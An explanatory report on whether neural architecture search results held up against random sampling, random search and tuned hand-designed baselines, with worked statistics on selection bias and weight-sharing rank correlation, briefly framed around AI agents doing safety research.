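# Did the gains from neural architecture search survive strong baselines, and what does that imply for AI agents doing safety research?

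## How architecture search works and what counts as a fair baseline

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated design of neural networks. A program proposes a design, trains a network with that design, measures its performance, and uses the result to decide what to try next. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) traces such attempts back almost three decades, but the idea became a mainstream research topic only after 2017, when Zoph and Le published a search that ran on 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks and produced networks competitive with hand-made ones. Hundreds of papers followed, most of them reporting a higher score than the last. Before crediting the search for a higher score, a researcher has to rule out other things that could have produced it.

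### The loop and its three parts

Every NAS method repeatedly proposes, trains and scores architectures. Each has three parts: a search space, a search strategy and an evaluation method.

The search space is the set of designs that the program may propose. Early searches designed whole networks layer by layer. Most later ones design only a cell, a small block of layers that the network repeats many times. A person then decides how many copies to stack and how to join them.

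*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) uses a well-known cell made of points joined by arrows. Each point holds an intermediate result, and each arrow applies one of eight operations to data passing from an earlier point to a later one. Four of the operations are convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), two are pooling operations (which replace each patch of the image with its largest or average value), one passes the data on unchanged, and one cuts the connection. A toy version with two inputs and two interior points has five arrows, two into one interior point and three into the other. With eight choices per arrow, there are 8⁵, or 32,768, possible cells. The cell *DARTS* uses for images has four interior points and 14 arrows, which gives 8¹⁴, or about 4.4 trillion, possible cells before applying a further rule that each interior point keeps only two of its incoming connections.

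People defined those trillions of options by choosing the eight operations, the number of points and the way the cells stack. Elsken and colleagues point out that this prior knowledge makes the search easier but also introduces a human bias that can keep the search from finding anything really new.

The search strategy is the rule that picks the next candidate. An evolutionary strategy takes a design that has scored well, changes one operation or connection, trains the result and adds it to the pool. A reinforcement learning strategy trains a separate controller network to propose designs, using their accuracy as the reward. DARTS places a weighted mixture of all eight operations on every arrow, adjusts the weights by gradient descent while the network trains, and keeps the operations with the largest weights at the end.

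The evaluation method is how a search scores each candidate. Training every candidate fully gives the most faithful scores but takes too much compute. Liu and colleagues list earlier searches that took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Researchers therefore cut training short or use weight sharing, which scores many designs with one set of trained weights. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, estimate that such shortcuts reduce compute by one to three orders of magnitude but make the scores less faithful. Researchers then retrain the finalists from scratch. A careful study chooses among them using validation data, which the search may also use, and reports accuracy on test data that played no part in any choice.

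An AI agent trying to raise a safety metric, such as a model's score on a deception test, runs this same loop over a much wider search space. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents write whole training programs, including the data, and compared human ideas with the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

### What each baseline can show

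*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) defines random sampling as drawing one design at random from the search space and using it, with no selection. Choosing a design this way takes almost no compute, and its expected score is the average over the space. If a network found by search does no better than this average, the search strategy has contributed nothing, however good the network is.

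Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, turned the comparison into a measure they call relative improvement:

RI = 100 × (accuracy of searched networks − accuracy of random ones) / accuracy of random ones

Both groups of networks come from the same search space and are trained the same way, so RI leaves out what the space and the training contribute to accuracy. For example, when random networks reach 97.03% accuracy and searched ones reach 97.30%, RI is about 0.28%.

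Random search draws many designs at random, scores each one and keeps the best. This makes it a stronger baseline, because it also benefits from selection. It lacks only a rule for choosing what to try next, so beating it on the same budget is evidence that a method's rule helps. Elsken and colleagues cite one such comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Random search reached a test error of about 4%, while evolution and reinforcement learning both reached about 3.5%.

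Both random baselines stay within the search space, so neither can show whether architecture search as a whole improved on existing methods. Showing that requires a tuned baseline, which is an existing simple method given the same tuning effort and training recipe as the new one. The training recipe is everything about how a network trains apart from its architecture, including data augmentation, regularization, and the number of passes through the data. A typical tuned baseline is an older hand-designed network retrained with the current recipe.

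All of these comparisons assume an equal budget, meaning that every method gets the same compute, the same number of scored candidates and the same background information. Lindauer and Hutter add that the time a researcher spends tuning the search method's own settings should count toward that budget, since otherwise the comparison ignores manual tuning that has merely moved from the network to the search.

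Early papers fell well short of this standard. Li and Talwalkar found that the original papers on ENAS and DARTS, two leading methods, used random-search baselines of one and eight architectures respectively. Li and Talwalkar's version of random search, which abandons weak candidates early, evaluated more than 300 architectures with the same compute as DARTS. One remedy, set out in *Show Your Work* (2019), is to report the expected best validation score as a function of the number of configurations tried. Readers can then compare two methods at the same number of tries, even if their developers stopped at different points.

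### Five sources of a reported gain

A new NAS paper usually changes several things at once, so the reported gain combines their effects. The gain can come from the search space, the training recipe, the search strategy, a poorly tuned baseline, or chance in selection.

A good search space can make nearly every candidate good. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10 and got an average accuracy of 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst design reached 96.18%. They then built a deliberately clumsy space, replacing the efficient convolutions with plain ones as large as 11 by 11 pixels, and trained 56 random designs from it. Accuracy shifted by only 0.18 points. They interpret this to mean that accuracy depends mostly on the hand-made skeleton of the cell and little on the operations the search chooses.

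The training recipe can matter even more. The same study trained eight random designs under a series of recipes. The plainest used 600 passes through the data, while the most elaborate used 1,500, along with heavy data augmentation and wider layers. The accuracy gap between those two recipes was over 3 percentage points, compared with 0.69 points for the largest gain over random sampling on CIFAR-10 from any of the study's eight search methods. Under the best recipe, one random design reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time.

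Any gain that the search space and training recipe don't explain may come from the search strategy, which is the focus of most papers. But it can also be an artefact of the comparison. An old method run with default settings or last year's training recipe, or a random search of only eight candidates, will look weak and make the new method seem better than it is. This error is hard to detect from the new method's results, because they can all be correct.

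### Chance in selection

The remaining source is selection bias, the tendency of the highest of many noisy scores to overstate the winner's quality. A network's score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, because it varies with the test examples and with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The network with the highest score therefore tends to be one that was lucky.

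Suppose that N candidates are all equally good and that their scores scatter around the common mean in a bell curve with standard deviation s. The best score will on average exceed the mean by about 1.5s for N = 10, 2.5s for N = 100 and 2.75s for N = 200. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that yields these multiples closely:

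expected excess ≈ s × (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

If s is 0.2 percentage points, a search through 100 identical candidates will typically report a gain of half a point over the average candidate, all of it due to chance. This false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 100 adds s, while going from 100 to 200 adds a quarter of s, so a small search already produces most of the false gain of a much larger one.

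The bell curve assumption is needed only for the exact multiples. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the bias appears whenever independent scores from the same distribution vary at all. Let F(x) be the probability that one score is at most x. The best of N scores is at most x only if all N are, which has probability F(x)ᴺ. When N > 1 and F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, F(x)ᴺ is smaller than F(x), so the best score is more likely than a single score to exceed x, and its average is higher.

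Real candidates differ in quality, so some of a winner's lead is usually genuine. How much of it survives on new data depends on how well the selection score predicts the new score. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) gives a formula for bell-shaped scores. If ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores, the winner's expected test score is the test mean plus ρ times the multiple above times the standard deviation of the test scores. The winner keeps its whole lead when ρ is 1 and loses more of it as ρ falls, until none is left at 0. In some of the paper's experiments on reading-comprehension models, the correlation was almost zero.

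The DARTS space seems to lie in between. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 random designs with two different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and the two rankings agreed only moderately (a Kendall's tau of 0.48, where 1 means identical order). That corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.7 if the scores are normally distributed. The best of their 214 designs scored 97.56%, which was 0.53 points above the average, so it should keep about 0.35 points of that lead if retrained. This rough estimate accounts only for the luck of the seed, since both rounds of training used the same test images.

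Running a search again can fail to reveal that its result is wrong. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) gives an example with 2,981 independent estimates, each with a true value of zero and a standard error of 0.1. The largest estimate averages about 0.354, and its standard deviation across repetitions is only about 0.033, a third of that for an estimate chosen in advance. Repeated searches would therefore agree closely on a wrong value, although two of them would select the same estimate only about once in 2,981 attempts.

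Under Biau's assumptions, scoring the chosen candidate on fresh data that had no influence on the choice removes the bias. This protection weakens if researchers keep checking the same data and adjusting to what they see. Biau also shows that similar candidates inflate the winner's score less than the same number of independent ones, because their random errors are correlated. Two hundred small variations on one idea will therefore inflate it by less than 2.75s.

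### A better result, and a result owed to the search

Two questions need separate answers from here on. Is the result better than what existed before? And is the search the reason?

A network that beats a tuned baseline on fresh test data and across several seeds is evidence of a better result. To credit the search for that result, a study also needs to show that the search beats random sampling and random search within the same space, with the same recipe and an equal budget. A study can pass either test without passing the other. The design that reached 98.15% was an excellent network, but it was sampled at random. A search strategy can also beat random search easily in a poor search space and still produce a network that loses to an old design trained with a modern recipe.

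An engineer who needs an accurate image classifier can use a network regardless of how it was found, but a laboratory deciding whether to run another 2,000 GPU-days of search needs to know whether the last 2,000 produced anything better than a random draw would have.

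## Searched recurrent cells against a tuned LSTM and random search

A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Its cell is the set of equations that updates this memory with each new word. The standard human design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 cell with gates that control what enters the memory and what stays in it. In 2016 a NAS program produced a cell that appeared to beat the LSTM by a wide margin. By 2019 other researchers had tested that cell against a tuned LSTM, and had tested two faster search methods against random search with a substantial compute budget.

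### A cell designed by a learned controller

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one recurrent network, the controller, to design the cell of another through a sequence of choices. The cell is a tree of small steps. At each step, the controller chooses whether to add or multiply two inputs and which of four activation functions to apply to the result. Its last choices determine how the cell's memory connects to the tree, an arrangement Zoph and Le took from the LSTM. These options allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, and the controller could try 15,000 of them.

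The benchmark was the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text on which a model predicts each next word. Its score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/60 would have a perplexity of 60, so lower perplexity is better. For each proposed cell, the program trained a two-layer network for 35 passes through the data and measured its perplexity on validation text. The controller's reward was a constant divided by the square of that perplexity. A reinforcement learning rule made choices more likely if they had led to above-average rewards. The program trained 400 networks at a time on 400 processors, and Li and Talwalkar put the total computation at about 10,000 CPU-days.

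The best human-designed model in Zoph and Le's comparison was the recurrent highway network, which had a perplexity of 66.0 with 24 million parameters (trained weights). The best LSTM had a perplexity of 68.5. The searched cell reached 64.0 with 25 million parameters and 62.4 with 54 million. A drop from 66.0 to 62.4 means that the model assigns the correct word a probability about 6% higher on average.

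Some of this lead may have come from tuning. After the search, Zoph and Le ran a grid search over the winning cell's learning rate, initialization, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and learning-rate schedule. The human designs got no new tuning, since their scores came from earlier papers. Using the same table of word vectors for input and output, a change outside the cell, lowered the searched cell's perplexity from 67.9 to 64.0, which is more than its claimed lead over the highway network.

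Zoph and Le compared their controller with random search in the same space. The controller's best cell beat the best random one, and its top 5 and top 15 cells were also better on average. This is good evidence that the search strategy helped within that space, but it doesn't show whether the cell would beat an equally tuned LSTM.

### The same tuner for every cell

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) ran that comparison in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. They tuned the LSTM, the recurrent highway network and the searched cell with Google Vizier, a program that uses the scores of earlier settings to propose better ones, without any knowledge of the model. Vizier adjusted the learning rate, weight decay, several kinds of dropout and the share of parameters used for word vectors, plus one more dropout setting for multi-layer LSTMs. The researchers continued tuning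 until the scores appeared to stop improving, which took thousands of training runs.

They also fixed the parameter count at 10 or 24 million for the word-level tests, so that no cell could score better just by being larger. Besides the Penn Treebank, they used Wikitext-2, a text collection about twice its size, and Enwik8, where the model predicts characters and is scored in bits per character (lower is better). The LSTM figures below are for the best depth they tried.

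| Cell | Penn Treebank, 10M | Penn Treebank, 24M | Wikitext-2, 10M | Wikitext-2, 24M | Enwik8, 46M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 59.6 | 58.3 | 69.1 | 65.9 | 1.30 |
| Searched cell | 62.7 | 59.7 | 75.9 | 69.8 | 1.33 |
| Recurrent highway network | 63.5 | 62.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 1.30 |

The searched cell came first in the published results, followed by the highway network and then the LSTM. After equal tuning, the LSTM came first on both word-level datasets and the searched cell came second. A one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters beat the published score of a searched cell with 54 million. Melis and colleagues had not handicapped the searched cell, since their tuning improved its score from 64.0 to 59.7 at about the same size. The LSTM had more to gain because earlier papers had tuned it less.

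The LSTM's lead over the searched cell is clearer at 10 million parameters than at 24 million. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new seeds, found that perplexity on the Penn Treebank varied by about 0.4, and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was reliable. At 24 million parameters the LSTM led by 1.4, but it had four layers, and they tried the searched cell with only one layer on this benchmark. A one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, about the same as the searched cell's 59.7. The single layer also may not have suited the searched cell, because Zoph and Le had scored their candidates in two-layer networks. At 10 million parameters both cells had one layer, and the LSTM led by 3.1, well beyond the variation between seeds.

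The searched cell compared less well with the LSTM on the other two datasets. On Wikitext-2 it trailed by 3.9 points at 24 million parameters and 6.8 at 10 million. Melis and colleagues suggest that its design may have overfitted to the Penn Treebank, where the search had selected it, but say that deeper versions would be needed to settle this. On Enwik8 both cells had four layers and the searched cell still came last, although all the models there had short training. Zoph and Le had reported better transfer to character prediction, where the searched cell beat an LSTM they trained themselves, by 1.228 bits to 1.243. However, they used the Penn Treebank text again and did not give the LSTM comparable automated tuning.

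The controller beat random search in its own search space, but the cell it found was no better than a well-tuned LSTM, a design from 1997.

### Two cheaper searches

Because this search took so much computation, researchers made it faster. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which keeps a controller but scores its candidates using shared weights. ENAS places every possible cell inside one large graph, and each proposed cell uses the weights for its own connections.

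Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the program makes a full pass through the training data, updating the shared weights with cells that the controller samples. In the second, it freezes those weights and updates the controller for about 2,000 steps, using scores on small batches of validation data as the reward. After training, it samples several cells, scores each on one small batch and retrains the highest-scoring one from scratch. On the Penn Treebank this took about 10 hours on one graphics processor.

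Pham and colleagues reported a perplexity of 55.8, while the conference version, *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameters Sharing*, gives 56.3. They attributed the improvement over earlier models solely to the cell's architecture. But they compared their result with the 62.4 that Zoph and Le had published for an older searched cell, even though Melis and colleagues had already tuned that cell to 59.7. Comparing 55.8 with the tuned result reduces the lead from 6.6 points to 3.9. As evidence that the controller mattered, Pham and colleagues trained one random cell, which scored 81.2.

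DARTS, described in the previous section, replaces the controller with gradient descent on the weights of a mixture of operations. Liu and colleagues alternate two updates. One adjusts the ordinary network weights w to reduce the training loss. The other adjusts the architecture weights α to reduce the validation loss. Ideally the network would train fully before each change to α, but that would be far too slow, so DARTS estimates the effect of training from a single step of size ξ:

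move α against the gradient of L_val(w − ξ∇L_train(w, α), α)

L_val and L_train are the validation and training losses, and the inner gradient is with respect to w. Results depend on the starting seed, so Liu and colleagues ran the search four times, briefly retrained each resulting cell and kept the one with the best validation score. They reported a perplexity of 55.7 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 59.4 for their random search with eight candidates. On CIFAR-10, they reported an average error of 2.76%, compared with 3.29% for their random search with 24 candidates.

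### Random search with early stopping

Li and Talwalkar noted that NAS is a special case of hyperparameter optimization, where random search was already known to be hard to beat. Their early-stopping version of random search uses a general tuning method called ASHA. Every architecture first trains for one pass through the data. The top quarter continue to four passes, the top quarter of those continue further, and so on up to a limit of 300 passes. ASHA promotes architectures as results arrive, so no processor has to wait for a round to finish.

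ASHA would take roughly 1,200 passes in total to search 300 candidates, compared with 90,000 for training all of them to the limit. About 75 candidates would reach four passes, 19 would reach 16, five would reach 64 and one would reach 256. However, ASHA can discard a good architecture that learns slowly at first.

On the Penn Treebank, Li and Talwalkar used ASHA to search the DARTS space of cells for two GPU-days, the same total as DARTS. They then trained the winner for 3,600 epochs and got a perplexity of 56.4, close to the 56.3 published for ENAS. On CIFAR-10, they gave ASHA nine GPU-days and their own run of DARTS ten. ASHA evaluated more than 700 architectures, and the winner's best training run had an error of 2.85%, compared with the 2.89% published for ENAS.

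The CIFAR-10 figure makes random search look better than its average result, because it is the lowest error from ten training runs with different seeds. Those runs averaged 3.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. From luck alone, the best of ten such runs should fall about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, at 2.83%. The ENAS figure has no reported spread across seeds, so it may also be a lucky run, and a later run of ENAS by Liu and colleagues scored 2.91%. The comparison supports the claim that random search came close to ENAS on images, but it is weak evidence that random search did better.

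DARTS still beat this baseline on both tasks. When Li and Talwalkar reran it, they got 55.9 on the Penn Treebank and an average error of 2.78% on CIFAR-10, close to the published results. Its half-point lead on the Penn Treebank is smaller than the 1.0 that Melis and colleagues considered reliable. Its 0.25-point lead on CIFAR-10 is too large to be explained by training seeds, since each network was trained ten times. But the CIFAR-10 comparison covers only one winning network from each method, and the DARTS network had 3.3 million parameters while the ASHA network had 2.2 million.

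### Random search with weight sharing

Li and Talwalkar next asked whether DARTS owed its lead to its gradient-based search or to weight sharing. They built a method that shares weights as ENAS and DARTS do but makes all its architectural choices at random. It has three stages:

1. For each small batch of training data, the program draws a random architecture and updates only the weights that architecture uses. It then draws a fresh set of random architectures (2,000 on the Penn Treebank), scores them with the shared weights and keeps the best.
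2. It repeats the first stage four times with different seeds, retrains the four winners from scratch and keeps the best of them.
3. It trains the remaining architecture at full length, or with ten seeds on CIFAR-10, to get the final result.

This procedure does not learn which architectures to propose. It reached a perplexity of 55.5 on the Penn Treebank, slightly better than DARTS and the best of any NAS method at the time. Its average error on CIFAR-10 was 2.85%.

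| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, published | 56.3 | 2.89 |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2.76 ± 0.09 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 ± 0.12 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 ± 0.13 |
| Random search with weight sharing, first run | 55.5 | 2.85 ± 0.08 |
| Random search with weight sharing, later runs | 56.5 | 2.86 to 3.00 |

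When Li and Talwalkar repeated the whole Penn Treebank procedure with new seeds, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5. This change is larger than any difference between the DARTS and random-search results in the table. On CIFAR-10, the headline error of 2.85% was the best of six complete runs. The other five had average errors of 2.86%, 2.88%, 2.95%, 2.98% and 3.00%, and the mean of all six was 2.92%. All six had lower error than ASHA, which suggests that weight sharing itself was useful. DARTS had lower error than all six, though only by 0.07 points in the closest case.

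Li and Talwalkar also tuned their random search by hand. With settings taken from DARTS, the random search's four CIFAR-10 winners had an average error of 3.45% after retraining, compared with 2.94% for the winners in their DARTS run. They reduced the average to 3.03% by training the shared weights longer, using a larger network and scoring more candidates. The GPU-days they report for the search do not include this experimentation. They point out that the DARTS settings may have needed considerable tuning too. They also note that they did no further tuning of the final networks, which on the Penn Treebank were trained with settings chosen for the DARTS cell.

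Another weakness of the CIFAR-10 comparison is that Li and Talwalkar chose among the four retrained winners by test error, so they selected and evaluated the network on the same images. They did this for both DARTS and random search, which limits the bias in the comparison between them, but the reported errors for both are probably a little too low.

In Li and Talwalkar's comparison, an LSTM with an improved form of dropout scored 57.3 with manual settings and 56.3 after tuning with ASHA. The tuned score equals the published ENAS score and is within 0.6 points of DARTS, though the tuning took 13 GPU-days and the DARTS search took two. Another LSTM, with a hand-designed change to its output layer, reached 54.4, better than every searched cell. Li and Talwalkar expected the same change to help their own cell too, so the result doesn't prove that the LSTM cell was superior, but it does mean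 that the change to the output layer helped more than anything the searches had found inside the cell.

### Results that other researchers could not repeat

The ENAS score of 56.3, which random search nearly matched, is doubtful. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce it when they trained the published ENAS cell with the code its developers had released. Liu and colleagues got 58.6 for ENAS with the DARTS training code. If 58.6 is the fairer figure, early-stopped random search beat ENAS by more than two points. The ENAS developers later released new code and results that they said reproduced their original ones, but Li and Talwalkar had not checked this.

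They then examined 12 papers that introduced NAS methods at three leading machine learning conferences from 2018 onward. Repeating a result exactly requires the search code, the code for training the final network, the seeds and a record of any hyperparameter tuning. None of the 12 papers supplied all four. Six released their search code, and none released its seeds.

This finding is limited, because a result can hold up without being exactly repeatable, as the second run of DARTS did. But 10 of the 12 papers reported only the best architecture, presumably from a single run of the search. Runs of one method varied so much in Li and Talwalkar's experiments that a single run cannot rank methods that differ by a few tenths of a point.

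Li and Talwalkar's DARTS run shows how unstable the choice of cell could be. Liu and colleagues had picked among their four CIFAR-10 cells after training each for 100 epochs. When Li and Talwalkar trained their own four cells for 600 epochs, the cell that ranked first at 100 finished last, and the one that ranked third finished first. Their close reproduction of the published error therefore depended partly on a longer selection step, which took six GPU-days instead of one.

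### Small benchmarks and an inherited search space

All of this evidence comes from a few small datasets. Because the Penn Treebank is so small, regularization (techniques such as dropout that discourage memorizing the training text) has a large effect on the score. For example, the models of Melis and colleagues got about six points worse without shared word vectors, while the cells they compared differed by four points or less. Small differences between cells may matter more on larger datasets, where regularization matters less. The searched cell showed no sign of this on Enwik8, but that is only one dataset. Language modelling has since moved from recurrent networks to transformers, so the choice between these cells no longer matters much in practice.

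The success of random search also depends on the search space. Li and Talwalkar drew their cells from the space that Liu and colleagues built, which borrowed its operations from Zoph and Le and from ENAS. Information can bypass each step in its recurrent cells, an idea taken from the hand-designed highway network. Even a randomly chosen cell therefore contains a good deal of expert design. Random search can match DARTS in such a space, but that doesn't show that random choices would work in a cruder one. Zoph and Le's controller did beat random search in an earlier space with different rules.

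Li and Talwalkar proposed measuring how many times more compute random search needs to reach the same score as the new method, which would make such comparisons easier to interpret. They did not calculate this for DARTS. That would require many repeated searches at several budgets, and the experiments they did run had already taken months and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

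## Searched image networks against networks drawn at random

Li and Talwalkar let random search score hundreds of candidates and keep the best. Two papers at ICLR 2020 used a baseline that was easier to beat, training single networks drawn at random with no selection. A search that takes hours or days of compute should beat this baseline comfortably. On CIFAR-10, most of the methods tested beat it by less than half a percentage point, and some did worse.

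### Ten searches against ten single draws

In *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) tested ENAS, DARTS and NAO. NAO turns each architecture into a list of numbers, trains a predictor of performance on those numbers, and follows the predictor's gradient towards new designs. The researchers ran each search ten times with different seeds and trained the best network from each run from scratch. For the baseline, they drew ten architectures at random from the same space, one per seed, and trained them the same way. They call this baseline random search, but in Lindauer and Hutter's terms it is random sampling.

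The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten seeds.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity (lower is better) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 ± 1.92 | 96.79 ± 0.11 |
| DARTS | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 96.62 ± 0.23 |
| NAO | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 96.86 ± 0.17 |
| Random sampling | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 96.44 ± 0.19 |

On the Penn Treebank, no search method beat random sampling. ENAS and DARTS did not differ significantly from it, and NAO was significantly worse. The best cell in the experiment was a random one, with a perplexity of 57.60. After longer training it reached 55.93, close to the 55.7 that Yu and colleagues got from DARTS with the seed its developers had released. The DARTS cells from their own ten runs, which started at the next seed number, averaged 60.61, though with shorter training.

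The CIFAR-10 results are more favorable to the searches than the paper's summary, which describes them as similar to the random policy on average. ENAS led by 0.35 points and NAO by 0.42, and in the paper's tests, gaps that large had a probability of 0.01 or less of arising by chance. DARTS led by 0.18 points, which was not significant, and BayesNAS scored about half a point below random sampling. So two of the four searches produced a small but probably real gain on images over a baseline that needs no search compute.

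### Eight methods on five datasets

Yang and colleagues asked whether such gains carry over to other images. They collected eight methods that had available code and could search CIFAR-10 in under four GPU-days. Most were variants of DARTS. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes), Sport8 (eight sports), MIT67 (67 kinds of indoor scene) and Flowers102 (102 species of flower).

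For each method and dataset, the study ran eight searches and drew eight random architectures from the method's search space. It trained all 16 networks with the method's own training recipe and the same training seed. The table gives the relative improvement (RI) of the searched networks over the random ones, in percent, for six of the eight methods.

| Dataset | DARTS | PDARTS | NSGANET | ENAS | CNAS | NAO |
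|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.32 | 0.52 | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.37 | −3.44 | −0.89 | −0.01 |
| Sport8 | −0.13 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.67 | −1.06 | −2.05 |
| MIT67 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 2.00 | 0.13 | −0.66 | −1.53 |
| Flowers102 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.47 | 0.47 | −2.48 | −0.13 |

Across the eight methods and five datasets, 13 of the 40 RI values are negative, and 12 of those are on datasets other than CIFAR-10. CNAS has the largest gain on CIFAR-10 but does worse than random sampling on every other dataset. Only PDARTS beats random sampling on all five. The average RI is 0.27% on CIFAR-10 and 0.10% on the other four datasets.

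The likely reason is that the developers had tuned their methods' hyperparameters on CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues mostly kept those settings for the other datasets. A negative entry may therefore reflect unsuitable settings more than a bad search strategy, and a developer who retuned CNAS for flowers might well get a positive number. But retuning would take compute and human effort, and NAS was supposed to remove that work on a new dataset. None of the eight methods' developers had reported how long their tuning on CIFAR-10 took.

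Many of the entries are too small to interpret. If accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.23 points across networks, as they do for random DARTS networks on CIFAR-10, the difference between two averages of eight networks has a standard error of about 0.12 points. The ENAS entry of 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero by that measure, but the DARTS entry of 0.32 probably isn't. Sport8 has only about 316 test images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.3 points and the DARTS entry of −0.13 means very little. The larger losses, such as −3.44 for ENAS on CIFAR-100, are harder to dismiss.

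RI also makes gains look small when accuracy is already near 100%. An RI of 0.32% on CIFAR-10 is about 0.3 points of accuracy, which removes roughly a tenth of the errors made by a network with 97% accuracy. An engineer might value that reduction, even though it is a modest gain for a search.

### How weight sharing scrambles the ranking

The gains may have been small because the searches relied on inaccurate scores. Most of the methods rank candidates using shared weights, and that ranking may not match the one obtained by training each candidate separately. To test this, Yu and colleagues needed search spaces in which they knew every architecture's true performance.

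For recurrent cells, they reduced the space to two interior points with four operations and trained each of the resulting 2! × 4² = 32 cells ten times. For image networks, they used NAS-Bench-101, a published table of CIFAR-10 accuracies from three training runs of each of the 423,624 architectures in a small space. They then trained one set of shared weights, using a randomly chosen architecture for each small batch of data, and ranked the architectures by their performance with those weights.

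They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. This statistic takes every pair of architectures and checks whether both rankings put the same one first:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. For the recurrent cells, τ averaged −0.004 over ten runs, so the shared weights ordered pairs about as well as chance. For the image networks, τ fell from 0.441 in a space with four points to 0.195 in the full space with seven. About 60% of pairs in the full space were therefore in the right order.

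Better scores did help the searches. When Yu and colleagues let ENAS and NAO learn from the true accuracies in NAS-Bench-101, the average network that ENAS found improved from 91.83% to 93.54%, and the average for NAO improved from 92.59% to 93.08%. They also estimated how often the best network from ten searches would beat the best of ten random draws. If that network ranks r-th among N architectures, then all ten draws must rank below it:

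probability of beating random = (1 − r/N)¹⁰

(The paper prints the formula with an extra "1 −", which would give the opposite probability, but its reported values match this version.) With shared weights, this probability was 0.07 for ENAS, 0.24 for DARTS and 0.62 for NAO. With true accuracies, it rose to 0.90 for ENAS and 0.92 for NAO.

This is good evidence that weight sharing was holding the search strategies back, but weaker evidence that they beat random search, because ten random draws is very few. The best network from ten NAO searches that used true accuracies ranked 3,543rd. A random search that looked up about 120 accuracies in the same table, only 12 for each NAO search, would on average find a network of similar rank.

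The search methods look better against a weaker baseline. Even with shared weights, all three found networks whose average accuracy was above the mean for the space, 90.93%. Some very bad architectures pull that mean down, so beating a single random draw is easy, but beating the best of ten is much harder.

Other researchers found that rankings from shared weights were also unstable. In one training run in *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the correlation with the true ranking varied between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten passes through the data, so the quality of the ranking depended on when training stopped. In *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), researchers scored 10,000 candidates, trained the shared weights for another tenth of a pass and scored them again. The τ between the two rankings was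 only 0.547, so more than a fifth of all pairs had swapped order. DARTS has no separate score for each candidate, but *SGAS* (2019) compares how DARTS ranked cells during the search with how they ranked after full training. The τ was 0.16 for a simplified version of DARTS and −0.29 for the full version.

Part of the problem was poor tuning of the shared weights. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann, 2021) tested 14 choices in how to build and train them, using over 700 GPU-days. Stopping architectures of different widths from sharing weights raised the rank correlation on NAS-Bench-101 from 0.22 to 0.46. The measure was a variant of Kendall's tau that ignores accuracy differences below 0.1 points. In the DARTS space, the correlation stayed around 0.2.

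With the tuned weights, random search reached 93.12% on NAS-Bench-101, up from 89.89% and ahead of the earlier results for ENAS, DARTS and NAO. Only random search got the new tuning, so the comparison favors it. In the DARTS space, where the earlier searches had been better tuned, random search reached 97.08%, still behind DARTS at 97.37%.

### How much there was to find

Accurate scores are of limited use if the candidates are nearly equal. The 214 random DARTS networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 differed little from their average of 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and some of that narrow spread comes from the seed. The paper doesn't estimate how much, but its figures are enough for a rough calculation:

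1. The best of 214 draws from a bell curve should lie about 2.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is 97.67%. The best network scored 97.56%, slightly less, so there is no sign of an exceptional design at the top.
2. If the seed adds random variation with standard deviation s, two training runs of one network will differ by 2s/√π on average, or about 1.13s. The average difference for the 32 networks that the researchers trained twice was 0.13 points, so s is about 0.115.
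3. Squaring gives a seed variance of 0.013, compared with a total variance of 0.053. The seed therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variance, and the designs account for the rest.
4. The best network led the average by 0.53 points. It should keep about three quarters of that lead when retrained with a new seed, or roughly 0.4 points.

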